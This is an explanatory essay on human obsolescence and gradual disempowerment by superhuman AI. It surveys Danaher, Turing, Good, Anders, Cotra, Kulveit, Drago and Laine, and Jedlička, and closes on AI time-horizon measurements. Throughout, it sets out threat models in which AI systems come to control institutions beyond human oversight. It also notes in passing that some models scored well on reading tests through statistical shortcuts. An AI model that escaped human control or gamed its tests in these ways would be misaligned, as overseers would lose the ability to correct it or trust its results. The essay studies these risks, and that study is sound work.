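# Human obsolescence and responsibility for human survival in a world with superhuman AI

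## What does it mean to call humans obsolete?

Humans are obsolete when what they do no longer matters much to their own well-being or to the course of the world. Writers have worried about human obsolescence since the early years of electronic computing, and a few have welcomed it. The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher opens *Automation and Utopia* (2019) with the sentence "Human obsolescence is imminent" and goes on to claim that what people do matters less and less to how well they live and to what becomes of the planet.

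Danaher called a thing obsolete when it is "no longer useful or used". An obsolete thing can still exist, so he was not predicting extinction. He acknowledged that calling humans obsolete looks wrong at first. About 7.6 billion people were alive when he wrote, and by an estimate he cited, humans together with their livestock and pets made up less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of land vertebrates 10,000 years ago and 98 per cent by the late twentieth century. He drew his first evidence from farming. Food is as important as ever, but most people's labour is no longer needed to produce it. In Western European countries, between 30 and 70 per cent of the population worked in agriculture in 1800, and by 2012 the share had fallen below 5 per cent, while productivity rose.

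Around the time of the book's launch, Danaher softened the slogan. In *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, an interview with the podcaster Luke Robert Mason, he called it "a little bit of rhetorical hyperbole" and said that people would not become irrelevant to the future, but that their activities would count for less. He also agreed with Mason that he was talking about the workplace and not about humanity's place on Earth. Yet on the first page of the book he had made a broader claim, that people would stop controlling the fate of their species.

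### Four meanings of the word

Someone who calls humans obsolete may mean that the economy no longer needs human workers, that people no longer decide how the world goes, that machines could carry on without people, or that human existence no longer has a point. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false, as some hypothetical cases show.

In a hypothetical country, machines do all the work and the citizens live on a dividend. The citizens are of no use as workers, but they still govern by voting on what the machines should make. The machines also depend on them, because every machine shuts down unless a yearly referendum renews its licence. And the citizens still have children to raise and friends to see.

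Suppose software set every wage, law and work rota in a country, and people carried out its orders, including orders to repair the computers. Their labour would be indispensable and they might find plenty to live for, but they would decide nothing. This is disempowerment, the loss of the ability to influence how the world is run, whether or not people stay alive and comfortable. Serfs were in a similar position, though they were ruled by other people rather than by software.

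Suppose an automated base on the Moon could mine its own metal and build its own spare parts forever, even if everyone on Earth died. AI of this kind is self-sufficient. People on Earth might keep their jobs and votes and govern just as before, but they could no longer be sure that the machines cannot outlast them.

Pointlessness is harder to picture, because people disagree about what the point of human life is, if it has one. Suppose the point is to discover the deepest truths about the universe, and a machine prints all of them and then breaks down. People would have lost the purpose they had lived for, but they would still have to grow food, hold elections and, if they wanted the machine back, repair it.

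These cases show that the meanings are logically separate, but whether humans in a real society could lose one kind of importance and keep the rest depends on how its institutions work.

Danaher's later paper, *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines obsolescence more exactly, as always relative to some goal or standard. On this account, it makes little sense to call a person obsolete without saying for what. People become obsolete when their capacities no longer match what their society requires, which can happen because they have declined, the standard has changed, or a rival has improved. The "human computers" who once did arithmetic by hand for scientific and military research lost none of their skill, but digital machines raised the standard until nobody wanted that skill any more.

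He also distinguished actual obsolescence from perceived obsolescence, and narrow obsolescence, which affects a few activities, from general obsolescence, which affects most or all of them. People can feel far more obsolete than they are. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a September 2026 review in Jacobin, describes the reviewer's friend, a software engineer who dreads hearing colleagues ask why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude usually solves it within minutes. The friend still has his job, but it hurts him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. He may well be obsolete for that one activity, but the evidence doesn't support the feeling of being replaceable altogether.

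Danaher doubted that human obsolescence could be both actual and general. Machines would have to take over every purpose that people serve, and he thought there was no finite list of these because people keep finding new things to do. Some activities are also valuable in themselves. Computers have long beaten people at chess, for example, but people still enter tournaments and work hard to improve. How far he took this argument is not quite clear. He called actual-general obsolescence incoherent in the paper's abstract but only "uncertain" in the body, partly because a society committed to the work ethic might not find new roles for people quickly enough.

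The argument is a good response to the fear that life would lose its point, but not to the fear that humans would lose control, because people could be content playing chess in a world they have no say in running.

### From narrow success to superhuman AI

Narrow success means that an AI performs at or above human level in one bounded task, such as playing chess, taking a mathematics test or reading medical scans. Superhuman AI would outperform the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking and planning. Most of the argument about obsolescence depends on whether, and how, narrow success leads to superhuman AI.

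When machines outperform people at one task, the people usually move to other tasks. Danaher gave Mason the example of a law firm, whose lawyers review documents, research cases, look after clients and argue in court. Software had become good at document review and was starting to do research. A firm that buys it may need fewer hours of both, but its lawyers can spend more time with clients and judges. Superhuman AI would remove that option, at least for work that consists of thinking, because it would be better at the other tasks too. Even a long record of machines outperforming people at single tasks is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people have no other tasks to move to.

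Danaher suggested that paid work could dwindle without anyone building a single machine that is good at everything. Developers are building many narrow systems at once, each good at something different, while a person takes 20 to 30 years to train for the workplace. Machines might therefore learn neighbouring tasks before displaced workers could. This is a reasonable worry about jobs, though he acknowledged that retraining was partly a matter of political will. It leaves open whether a large collection of narrow systems could govern a country.

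### Turing, Good and Anders

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked what would follow if thinking machines were possible and people built them. He expected intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian novel about a people who gave up their machines for fear of being overtaken. Turing had given reasons to think that machines would become cleverer than people, but none to think that the cleverer party would take control.

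I. J. Good (1966), a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

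People who quote the passage sometimes omit that proviso, as a Gizmodo article does by replacing it with dots. They also tend to leave out Good's opening claim, which may surprise readers who know him only for the intelligence explosion. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, a forecast that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reproduced in his essay *Technological Singularity*. The date was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about dates, but that does not settle whether his reasoning about self-improvement was sound.

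The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders thought humans were already obsolete when his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, came out in 1956. The first of its two volumes appeared in English in December 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, which Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced as the first English translation. According to Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, the German noun *Antiquiertheit* is closer to "antiquatedness" and sounds old-fashioned even to Germans.

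The book starts from a 1942 diary entry. Anders, then in exile in California, had visited a museum of technology with a companion, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back when a complicated machine started up. Anders thought he was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were beside the machine, and named the feeling "Promethean shame". He traced this shame to what he called the "Promethean gap", meaning that people can make more than they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. His chief example was the hydrogen bomb, whose makers could not picture what it would do. This kind of obsolescence differs from the law firm's because nobody has replaced the bomb-makers, but their imagination has failed to keep up with what they made.

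Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, admires Anders but criticizes him from a socialist perspective. Dawsey argues that blaming a gap within every human being obscures the difference between those who own the machines and those who work them, as well as the competition for profit that shapes which machines get built. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to Turing and Good, who wrote about "machines" and "man" but hardly mentioned employers.

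### The word in current use

*Obsolete*, a 2026 book by the journalist Garrison Lovely, focuses on the owners of capital. It describes what he calls the "Obsoleting Project", the attempt by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to replace human labour altogether. In Lovely's account, owners have for centuries been able to replace some labour with capital, such as tractors, but they still needed people, who take a long time to raise and educate. A machine that "produces labor itself" would remove that need. Lovely expects the gains to go mainly to those who already have capital, and he considers the outcome a political matter that the public can still decide.

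To show that the companies mean it, Lovely quotes OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". The definition is good evidence of what the company wants, but not that it will succeed, and Lovely grants that some of the people involved doubt it will. The definition also covers only work, so a machine could meet it while parliaments kept all their powers.

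The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, reflects a broader worry. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Good's definition. The preamble mentions "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" separately from extinction, so someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still sign it. The signatories formed an unusual coalition, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince and Hinton, an AI pioneer, alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

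The institute also polled Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an account of the launch, reports that 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, since people can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

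### Two readings of the question

Suppose superhuman AI arrives. Who then answers for whether people survive and live well?

One reading is that humans would no longer control their own survival. Machines that plan far better than people would run whatever survival depends on, and how well people lived would depend on what the machines did. The actor Stephen Fry, one of the signatories quoted by Hardin, spoke of a power that we could "neither understand nor control". Danaher's history of farming suggests a comparison. Cattle, sheep and chickens came to depend on humans for their survival, and although they are numerous enough to make up part of that 98 per cent of vertebrate mass, they don't decide what happens to them. If people stood to machines as livestock stand to farmers, a large and well-fed human population would not show that humans were in charge of their future.

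The opposite reading starts from Good's hope. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also signed the statement, said that advances in AI "could unlock solutions to major global challenges", even as he warned of the risks. If machines could cure plagues, deflect asteroids and protect harvests, the remaining dangers would come mostly from human choices, such as starting a war or keeping a cure from those who cannot pay. Nobody is to blame for a famine that nobody could have prevented, but a government that could prevent one by using a machine would have to answer for letting it happen. On this reading, better machines increase human responsibility, though Anders would have doubted that people could imagine the consequences well enough to bear it.

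Both sides can agree about how capable the machines would be. They disagree about who would direct the machines, which is the question Good's proviso addresses. If the machines cannot be kept under control, the first reading is hard to reject. But controlling each machine may not be enough to support the second, because people with perfectly obedient machines could still hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

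## How could AI leave people with no part in running the world?

People could hand decisions over to AI one at a time, and each choice to do so may be sensible for whoever makes it. A company may replace its clerks with AI because AI is cheaper, and an army may let software choose targets because the enemy already does.

The argument that such decisions would add up to a loss of control has five premises and a conclusion:

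1. AI will become better and cheaper than people at most of the work that matters, including planning and deciding. (Empirical: a forecast about technology.)
2. Firms, armies and states that keep relying on people will lose to those that don't. (Empirical: a claim about competition.)
3. Institutions have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. (Empirical: a claim about history.)
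4. Once institutions no longer need people, nothing else will make them serve people or listen to them as they do now. (Empirical: a forecast about politics.)
5. People will be unable to reverse the change, because losing influence in one area weakens them in the others. (Empirical: a claim about how societies fit together.)
6. Therefore, people will end up with no real part in running the world.

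All five premises are empirical, so evidence could count against any of them. Showing that the outcome would be bad would take a further argument about the value of having influence. The argument does not depend on AI being hostile or wanting anything.

Governments may serve people partly because they need them, but also because of elections, constitutions, habit and officials who care. These other reasons could remain even if AI removed the need. The argument that AI could leave people with no part in running the world therefore depends on these reasons giving way once the need is gone, which is harder to show than that the need would go.

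### The obsolescence regime

Even if AI becomes good enough at most work, people could still choose not to use it, unless refusing put them at too great a disadvantage. In *What we're doing here*, the opening post of the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2023) considers a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, which she calls the "obsolescence regime". In it, a firm that refuses to rely on AI loses its customers, an army that refuses loses its wars, and a state that refuses falls behind its rivals.

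Cotra's idea is about competition, so it doesn't require a machine that passes a particular test of intelligence. This is useful because people disagree about what the tests show. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that AI had not yet reached artificial general intelligence. She was disagreeing with a commentator who thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically had, and she asked for clearer milestones. One fairly clear milestone is whether a firm can stay in business without AI, and many firms still can.

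The claim that refusing AI brings too great a disadvantage is probably strongest for armies. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that commanders don't necessarily want to take people out of decisions, but the pressure of war may push them to do it anyway. He said Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, worried about rivals whose machines make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre also asked what an AI would have done in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. If speed wins battles, an army might hand over decisions to a machine with worse judgement than Petrov's, so people could lose control even before AI was better than they were at making decisions.

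Companies face a slower pressure to replace people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how AI might replace a large firm's staff from the bottom up, a process it calls "pyramid replacement". The firm would begin by hiring fewer junior staff, which cuts costs without sacking anyone. As the systems improved, it would lay off existing staff, perhaps during a recession or after a bad quarter, and the cuts would reach managers. Eventually only the top executives would be left, and some boards might decide that AI could do the executives' jobs better too. At every stage, a firm that held back would risk losing to a competitor that had not.

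In this story, AI at first helps an analyst do more, but the important change comes when keeping people involved makes the work worse. The same could happen to managers if AI became as capable as Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that can work on a task for days or weeks, order materials and give directions to people. Drago and Laine call the replacement of executives their most speculative step, and they suggest that people might keep an advantage in long-range planning, taste and local knowledge. They also expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow the process.

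Competition is also much weaker for some institutions than for others. A supermarket can go bankrupt, but no rival can put a town council or a court out of business for working slowly. Pressure to hand the council's work to AI would have to come from elsewhere, such as voters who want lower taxes or a national government that fears falling behind other countries.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed this worry into a theory of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence through many separate decisions to replace them with AI. In the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička treats their account as typical of its kind and contrasts it with older scenarios in which AI systems rapidly take over.

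Kulveit and colleagues make six claims. The first is that large social systems, such as markets and governments, broadly give people what they want today, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to.

They next claim that people keep these systems in line in two ways. People steer them on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. People also influence them simply because the systems run on human labour and thought. For example, a government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and a bank that plans a fraud needs staff who will keep quiet. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

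They infer from this that if the systems relied less on people, people would have less influence of both kinds. They add that some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and that AI would be better at earning those rewards. For example, a betting company already profits from people who cannot stop gambling. Its marketing staff might feel uneasy about looking for more of them, or might be bad at it, and replacing the staff with software would remove both obstacles.

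The last two claims are about combined effects. The first is that trouble in one system can worsen trouble in another. The second is that if many systems drifted away from what people want at the same time, people would be unable to control resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

People would lose their roles in the economy as both workers and decision-makers. Lower wages would matter here mainly because people with little money have little say in what companies produce. Drago and Laine imagine an extreme case in which much of the economy runs in loops that bypass human consumers. For instance, a mine might sell metal to a robot factory, which might sell its robots to the mine. Somebody would presumably own the mine and want something from it, so the loop would still serve some human purposes at first, though only those of very few people.

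The cultural part of the theory is about who makes the stories, arguments and jokes people live with. Until now, ideas have had to pass through human minds to spread, and people have usually had some chance to reject them. Kulveit and colleagues expect large amounts of AI-generated material to change how culture evolves, possibly by exploiting human weaknesses. Machines could also gain influence by becoming companions. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which Nozawa and colleagues (2026) placed robots in family homes. Within days, children had formed strong bonds with the robots, which could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. This is good evidence that people can form close relationships with machines, but it provides little evidence about whether a child would later take political opinions from one.

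In politics, the theory predicts a state that runs efficiently but gives citizens no part in governing. Software could assess taxes, decide benefit claims and police the streets. Ministers might stay in office and sign what the software recommended, because they could no longer understand the reasoning well enough to object.

A loss in any of these areas would make the others harder to defend. Workers who lose their jobs can no longer strike, and they have less money to give to parties, unions and newspapers. The companies that replaced them have more to spend on lobbying. A government that gets much of its revenue from those companies has a reason not to regulate them, and people who grew up taking advice from AI may not see anything to object to. None of these effects is certain. Losing a job also gives people more reason to vote for a party that promises to restrain AI, so the theory is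 right only if this kind of resistance is too weak to offset people's loss of influence.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. They look at "rentier states", which live largely on income from a resource such as oil, to see what governments do when they don't depend on their citizens for money. A state that lives on taxes has a reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more, while an oil state needs only enough skilled people to get the oil to port.

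Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse" that would work the same way. Governments would get their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and would have little reason to invest in people.

They suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplied about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries' budgets began to depend on AI companies the way Saudi Arabia's depends on oil, that would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

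The Democratic Republic of Congo is one of Drago and Laine's weaker examples. It has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Minerals still in the ground don't free a government from needing taxes, and in the passage Drago and Laine quote, the World Bank blames conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

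The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog make a more informative comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor when their long-serving autocrats came to power, and both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Child and infant mortality are slightly different measures, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

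So resource income did not determine how these two governments treated their people. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this for most of the Gulf monarchies but doubt that such a threat would help people in an autocracy with advanced AI. They argue that a ruler who made concessions out of fear could withdraw them later, that AI surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. If they are right, AI would remove the threat of revolt that, on Eibl and Hertog's account, made Oman turn out better. The record of oil states cannot confirm this, because every oil state so far has needed human police and soldiers.

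Norway fits the comparison less well. Drago and Laine count it as a rentier state, but it ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per inhabitant. They attribute Norway's success to timing, because it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable and largely honest civil service, when it discovered oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy beforehand did not.

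Norway shows that a state with another source of money doesn't have to neglect its citizens. It also gives today's democracies some reason for hope, since they too would have their institutions in place before the windfall came. But Norway has continued to need its people. Drago and Laine say in one place that it gets most of its earnings from resources, and in another that oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue. If the second figure is right, most of the state's money comes from elsewhere. Norwegians also staff the ministries, the schools and the army. Norway is therefore evidence about a state that needs its people somewhat less, while superhuman AI might produce a state that doesn't need them at all.

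Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He cites Mitt Romney, who told donors during the 2012 presidential campaign that 47 per cent of Americans paid no income tax and would never vote for him. These people were a problem for Romney because they could still vote. This is a good objection to the idea that governments listen only to those who fund them, but it's less comforting than it sounds, because Mowshowitz also thinks that ordinary people already have little effective influence.

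Drago and Laine cite older evidence that rulers share power with the people they need. It comes from the discussion of ancient weapons in *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes et al., 2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze arms, and that elite dominated. Iron could arm a much larger part of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread and economic inequality fell. This fits the argument well, but many other things changed over the same centuries, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the weapons made. Drago and Laine themselves say that the pull of incentives is not absolute.

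### What exactly people would lose

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over others from power to achieve one's ends. The two often go together, as they do for a rich politician, but AI could separate them. A woman living under an AI administration that nobody can vote out might have a better house than her parents had, doctors who can cure her illnesses, and the means to learn the cello or cross the Pacific if she wants to. She would have gained power to achieve her ends but lost her power over others, including her small share in the power to dismiss a government.

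The argument's most direct prediction is that people would lose power over others and over the institutions that shape their lives. This doesn't imply that they would be less able to get what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think people would eventually lose that ability too, but this conclusion also depends on the assumption that institutions nobody can influence would stop providing for people. If an administration reliably provided for them, that assumption would be false, but people would be just as disempowered.

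The separation cannot be complete, because some of what people want concerns how others live. If the woman wants to stop a dam from flooding the valley where she grew up, she needs the power to overrule whoever is building it, and a better house won't give her that. The same is true of anyone who wants their country to govern itself.

Her comfort would also be insecure. Drago and Laine advise people to worry about whether any arrangement in which they have no power will last, even one that keeps them well off. If the administration changed its priorities, the woman could ask it to reconsider but could not force it to.

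The distinction also helps show who loses power. Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge of powerful organisations at least for a while. The owners of AI companies might then have more power over others than anyone has ever had, while most people have almost none. It would be misleading to describe this as humanity losing control to AI. Humanity would lose control only if the owners also came to depend on systems they could not overrule, as in the company whose board replaces its executives.

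### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He closely examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society collapses. He regards both as technologically determinist, meaning they treat technology as the main cause of social change and people as recipients of that change.

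His main complaint is that feedback in both scenarios only reinforces the danger, and he says a model built that way will always end in disaster, whatever the facts are. In the scenarios, for example, lost jobs reduce people's political influence, which leads to weaker regulation and more lost jobs. But lost jobs may also counter the trend by making people angry enough to elect a government that taxes or bans the systems that replaced them.

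He thinks the scenarios also ignore how people interpret a technology. People respond to what they believe about it, and a belief can have effects even when it is false. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Similarly, the public reaction to layoffs may depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether people blame AI, and measuring what AI can do would not predict that reaction.

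People can also organise to act on their beliefs. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the American screenwriters' demands for protection in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs to it.

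Countries would also react differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use its control of the economy to slow or redirect the technology. He therefore expects several paths, at different speeds, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee global and permanent disempowerment. If the Chinese Communist Party restrained AI to protect its own rule, however, some humans would remain in charge, but ordinary citizens would have no more influence than before.

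People who have close relationships with AI systems may defend them, but people who feel that a system is restricting their freedom often resist to regain it, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička expects both reactions, sometimes within one society, and thinks they could contribute to a wider political backlash.

He combines these points in the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a threshold in what AI can do. A social singularity would be a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by the expectation that AI will soon reach that threshold. It might come first, and might even prevent AI from reaching the threshold, in which case predicting superhuman AI would have helped stop it from arriving.

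Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios are too smooth. His claim that they contain no opposing forces is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues. He himself acknowledges that they discuss ways of governing AI, and that they consider a revolt but expect an AI-equipped security apparatus to contain it. He also reads their scenario mainly as a forecast. They call for research and policy to prevent the outcome, so the scenario makes more sense as an account of what happens if nobody intervenes successfully. On that reading, a backlash that stopped the process would mean the warning had worked.

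Jedlička's historical examples also support less than he needs. They show that people resist, which few would deny, but not that resistance leaves people with more influence in the end. He grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he does not claim that future resistance would succeed. He says that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, that a gradual scenario might run for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that people could still lose control permanently.

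### Resisting alone and resisting together

The most serious reply to Jedlička is that whoever resists alone loses out to competitors. A firm that keeps its human staff on principle may lose customers to one that doesn't. Drago and Laine warn that governments face the same problem, since a state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind states that didn't. As Drago and Laine present it, work by McInnes and colleagues supports the general point. States can survive only with social arrangements that hold up against other states, and a new technology can make an arrangement more competitive even though it is worse for people.

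This reply challenges Jedlička's use of differences between countries as a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global. If some countries restrain AI and others don't, and AI brings wealth and military strength, the countries with the fewest restraints will set the pace for everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that stopping people from using better AI systems would take coordination on an unprecedented scale and far more intrusive rules than preventing their development would.

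Still, people don't always have to resist alone. If a law requires every supermarket in a country to keep human managers, no supermarket loses to a domestic rival by obeying. Customers may pay more for groceries, but they cannot easily shop abroad. Factories that export goods are more exposed to foreign rivals, though a large market such as the European Union can set conditions for what it imports. Armies are the most exposed, since a country that keeps people in command must either be confident that it can win anyway or have a verifiable agreement with its rivals.

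When people resist matters as much as how many of them do. The screenwriters could bargain in 2023 because the studios still needed their scripts, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone. This makes Jedlička's social singularity more important than he claims. If people react to what they expect AI to do, they may act while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes. If they wait until AI has replaced them, they will have lost their most effective means of resisting it.

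## What do successes in particular tasks show about running a society?

Workers can bargain only while someone needs their work, so their bargaining power depends partly on how much of that work AI can do. AI systems have passed exams, won games, written software, completed some freelance commissions and, recently, run a shop, but none has yet run a country or even a small town. To conclude from these successes that AI will also be better than people at running a society is to extrapolate, which is only sometimes reasonable.

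### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for decades, thought AI researchers kept extrapolating badly. He called their mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. According to his definition, quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the fallacy is to suppose that AI research has been moving along a single line towards true AI since it began, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing.

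The comparison is a good one because the monkey does get closer to the Moon. A plot of its height would rise with every branch, but one would have to study trees to learn that they stop growing at about a hundred metres. Rising AI scores similarly show that a method is working, but not how much further it will work.

People have called AI systems "first steps" throughout the history of the field. Mitchell found the phrase applied to IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, and its question-answering system, Watson. Forecasters were just as confident. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Several carmakers later promised self-driving cars for 2020.

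Mitchell thinks people also misjudge which tasks are hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer do well on an adult intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains, and the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine. This matters for government because politicians use much of their skill without noticing. A mayor may sense that a public meeting is turning against her before anyone says so, a skill that no exam in public administration would test.

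The names of the tests are misleading too. When machines beat the human average on a test called "reading comprehension", newspapers announced that computers read better than people. Mitchell points out that such tests cover a very limited version of the skill. Some machines had also learned to find the right answers from statistical patterns in the test material instead of by understanding the text.

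Her most speculative point is that human intelligence may be inseparable from bodies, emotions and common sense. She doubts that a machine could be brilliant at planning without any of these. But she argues from how human minds work, and a machine might reach the same results in another way.

None of this implies that AI will fail, because a conclusion reached through the first-step fallacy may still be true. Mitchell ended with open questions about how to measure progress towards general intelligence.

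### How the objection has aged

Mitchell was writing in mid-2021, before ChatGPT, and AI systems have since become much less narrow. Deep Blue could only play chess. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, surveys experiments in which versions of one general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude, played a video game, kept a shop, wrote a large program and published a phone app. Success at such varied tasks is stronger evidence of progress toward being able to run a society than success at chess alone.

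AI has also improved quickly. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was stuck at one point in the video game Pokémon Red for nearly 80 hours. A year later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler cost about $20,000 and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Kapoor and colleagues note that top models have reached the ceiling of many prominent benchmarks, or standard tests, within two years and are already near the ceiling of some replacements.

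So it has become risky to predict that AI will fail a particular test. But a benchmark has to be precisely specified and easy to mark automatically, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that anything precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. When a model passes a test that seemed out of reach a few months earlier, it may have become more capable in general, or its developers may have trained it on very similar problems. Probably both happen. Success that comes from training on similar problems does little to support a forecast about government, because developers have no marking scheme for governing to train on.

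### Time horizons and unchecked steps

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tries to measure progress without relying on any single skill. Its testers gather tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each takes a skilled person. They then check how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is defined in the same way. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

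According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, METR's 50% horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025. One difficulty with extending that curve from hours to weeks, and then to a four-year term of office, is that testers cannot measure a horizon much longer than their longest tasks. Once a model completes most of those, they can say only that its horizon is long.

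A more basic difficulty is that nobody would accept a water supply that worked half the time. Suppose a job consists of 1,000 steps, the AI gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and a single error ruins the job. If nobody checks the steps and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. To finish 99 times out of 100, the AI could afford only about one error in 100,000 steps.

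The same reasoning connects the horizons for different success rates. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), and the horizon for a success rate p is −ln(p)/λ. Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon cancels λ and leaves ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), which is about 0.32. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, a 90% horizon of about 2.4 hours, and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

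If a model's measured 80% horizon is well below 0.32 times its 50% horizon, its failures do not occur at a constant rate. Redwood Research expects a far bigger shortfall on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, would imply a 90% horizon of about 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work.

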